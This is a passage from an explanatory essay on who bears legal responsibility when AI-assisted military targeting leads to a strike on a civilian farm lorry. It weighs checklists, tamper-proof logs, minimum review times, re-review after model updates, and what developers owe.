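Sparrow describes deaths for which no one can fairly be held responsible, and Elish describes people blamed for failures they had little control over. The same strike could produce both of these opposite injustices. A court might acquit the captain while colleagues and newspapers treat the captain as the person who killed the family. Lowering the mental element to negligence would make it easier to hold someone responsible, but it would also increase the misplaced blame on the captain unless prosecutors also looked at whoever set the pace.

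### Is a completed checklist evidence or a shield?

The captain's 12 ticks would help the defence. They support the claim that the captain honestly believed the vehicle was a launcher, and make a breach of duty harder to show. A colonel could use the same form to argue that the headquarters had required proper care.

But a checklist can also help a prosecutor. Twelve items in 30 seconds leaves 2.5 seconds for each. If one item was "video reviewed" and the computer's log shows nobody opened the video, the tick was false. That wouldn't prove the captain knew the lorry was civilian, but it would weaken the captain's claim of an honest mistake and could justify discipline for the false entry. If the colonel received daily reports showing thousands of reviews at 30 seconds each, the forms would be evidence of what the colonel knew.

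An army can make the form more informative by asking for reasons. Coco mentions a proposal that operators fully explain why they validated a machine's target or chose not to veto it. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026), by the analyst Khyati Singh, offers three tests of real control: whether the operator could explain why the system recommended this target and what the system tends to get wrong, whether there was time for a legal assessment, and whether the operator could reject the recommendation even if it had a high score.

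The captain probably fails the checklist's question about time, and also the one about comprehension if nobody had mentioned the problem with pipe. Those answers would help defend the captain and would justify investigating the colonel. The checklist therefore protects the wrong people if investigators look no further than the signature. To be useful as evidence, it has to record the captain's working conditions as well as the captain's answers.

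### Secrecy and records

Outsiders can rarely examine such evidence. The Pentagon published a redacted report on Kunduz but classified the full report on Kabul to protect sources and methods. By late November 2026, it had not released its findings on the Minab school. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a targeting file can show an enemy which sensors cover a road. But the secrecy also means the institution under investigation decides how much the victims' families learn.

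Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, propose rules for European Union members. The rules would ban systems whose actions nobody can reconstruct after a strike, an arrangement they call "human beyond the loop", and make tamper-proof targeting logs the minimum condition for lawful use. For the lorry, a useful log would record the program's version and score, the images available, and which of them the captain opened and for how long, but it couldn't show whether the captain was paying attention.

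Küsters and Conradie would also require a minimum review time before anyone could act on a recommendation. That would prevent the colonel from demanding 120 approvals an hour from one officer, though a tired captain could let the time pass without reviewing anything. Members would have to report targeting errors involving AI to a shared, anonymised database. Parliamentary oversight bodies could use it, and researchers could see a redacted version.

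Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* calls for mandatory disclosure about the algorithm in reviews after a strike, treaty liability for civilian harm, and independent investigators with binding access, modeled on those in civil aviation. The aviation model may conflict with the proposals for new crimes. Air accident investigators mainly try to prevent the next crash, and pilots have more reason to speak openly when investigators aren't gathering evidence against them. A military officer who could go to prison for negligence would have good reason not to discuss the pace of work. Separate safety and criminal inquiries would help if the safety inquiry could keep its interviews confidential.

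### When the model changes

The log should record the program's version number because an update can change which mistakes the program makes. Suppose an army tests its program on 900 launchers and 100 farm lorries. The old version misses 45 launchers and labels five lorries as launchers, for an accuracy of 95 per cent. The new version misses only 15 launchers but mislabels 15 lorries. Its accuracy is higher, at 97 per cent, but it is three times as likely to propose a strike on a farm lorry.

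Article 36 of *Protocol I* requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. It doesn't specify when an updated system counts as new, and lawyers can dispute whether it covers software that only proposes targets. Directive 3000.09's rule on substantially changed algorithms doesn't apply to the program that labelled the lorry. A sensible rule would be to repeat the legal review whenever tests show a rise in any error that could lead to an attack on civilians, even if overall accuracy improves.

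Such a rule depends on having the right tests. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, argue that companies mostly test large language models in controlled settings, and that the tests that decide whether a model is safe enough to sell don't cover compliance with the law of war. They want armies to test the whole system, including the staff, the screen and the pace of work, before deployment and throughout its use, with independent auditors. Otherwise, a program that passes its tests with an analyst who has ten minutes might fail with a captain who has 30 seconds.

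The Pentagon has cut its civilian-harm staff, leaving fewer people to do some of this work. Shoker and Dorsey cite the Pentagon's own report that one unit, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025. The report also says that the centre added a layer of civilian information to Maven, and that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate such information by 97 per cent in an exercise. Shoker and Dorsey point out that saving time does not necessarily mean protecting civilians better.

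### What the developer owes

The engineers who trained the program may understand its faults better than anyone in the headquarters. If they deliberately wrote unlawful targeting criteria into it, that could lead to a war crime. For an ordinary design error, Sparrow thinks it fair to blame programmers only if they were negligent. If they disclosed a limit and the army used the system anyway, Sparrow would hold those who sent it into battle responsible.

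That gives developers a reason to disclose faults, but also to disclose them badly. A manual that lists 200 possible errors may protect the company without helping the captain, who needs the warning about pipe to appear on the screen, beside the lorry. Elish describes a similar arrangement in aviation, where an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, even though people handle sudden handovers poorly. A company could likewise describe its targeting software as advisory and blame every wrong strike on the person who accepted the advice.

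Under the June 2026 memorandum, an American supplier that discovers the fault after delivery can't switch the program off by itself, but it can send a warning. A dated warning would count in the company's favour. If it reached the colonel before the strike, it would also be evidence that the colonel kept the pace at 120 reviews an hour despite knowing about the fault.
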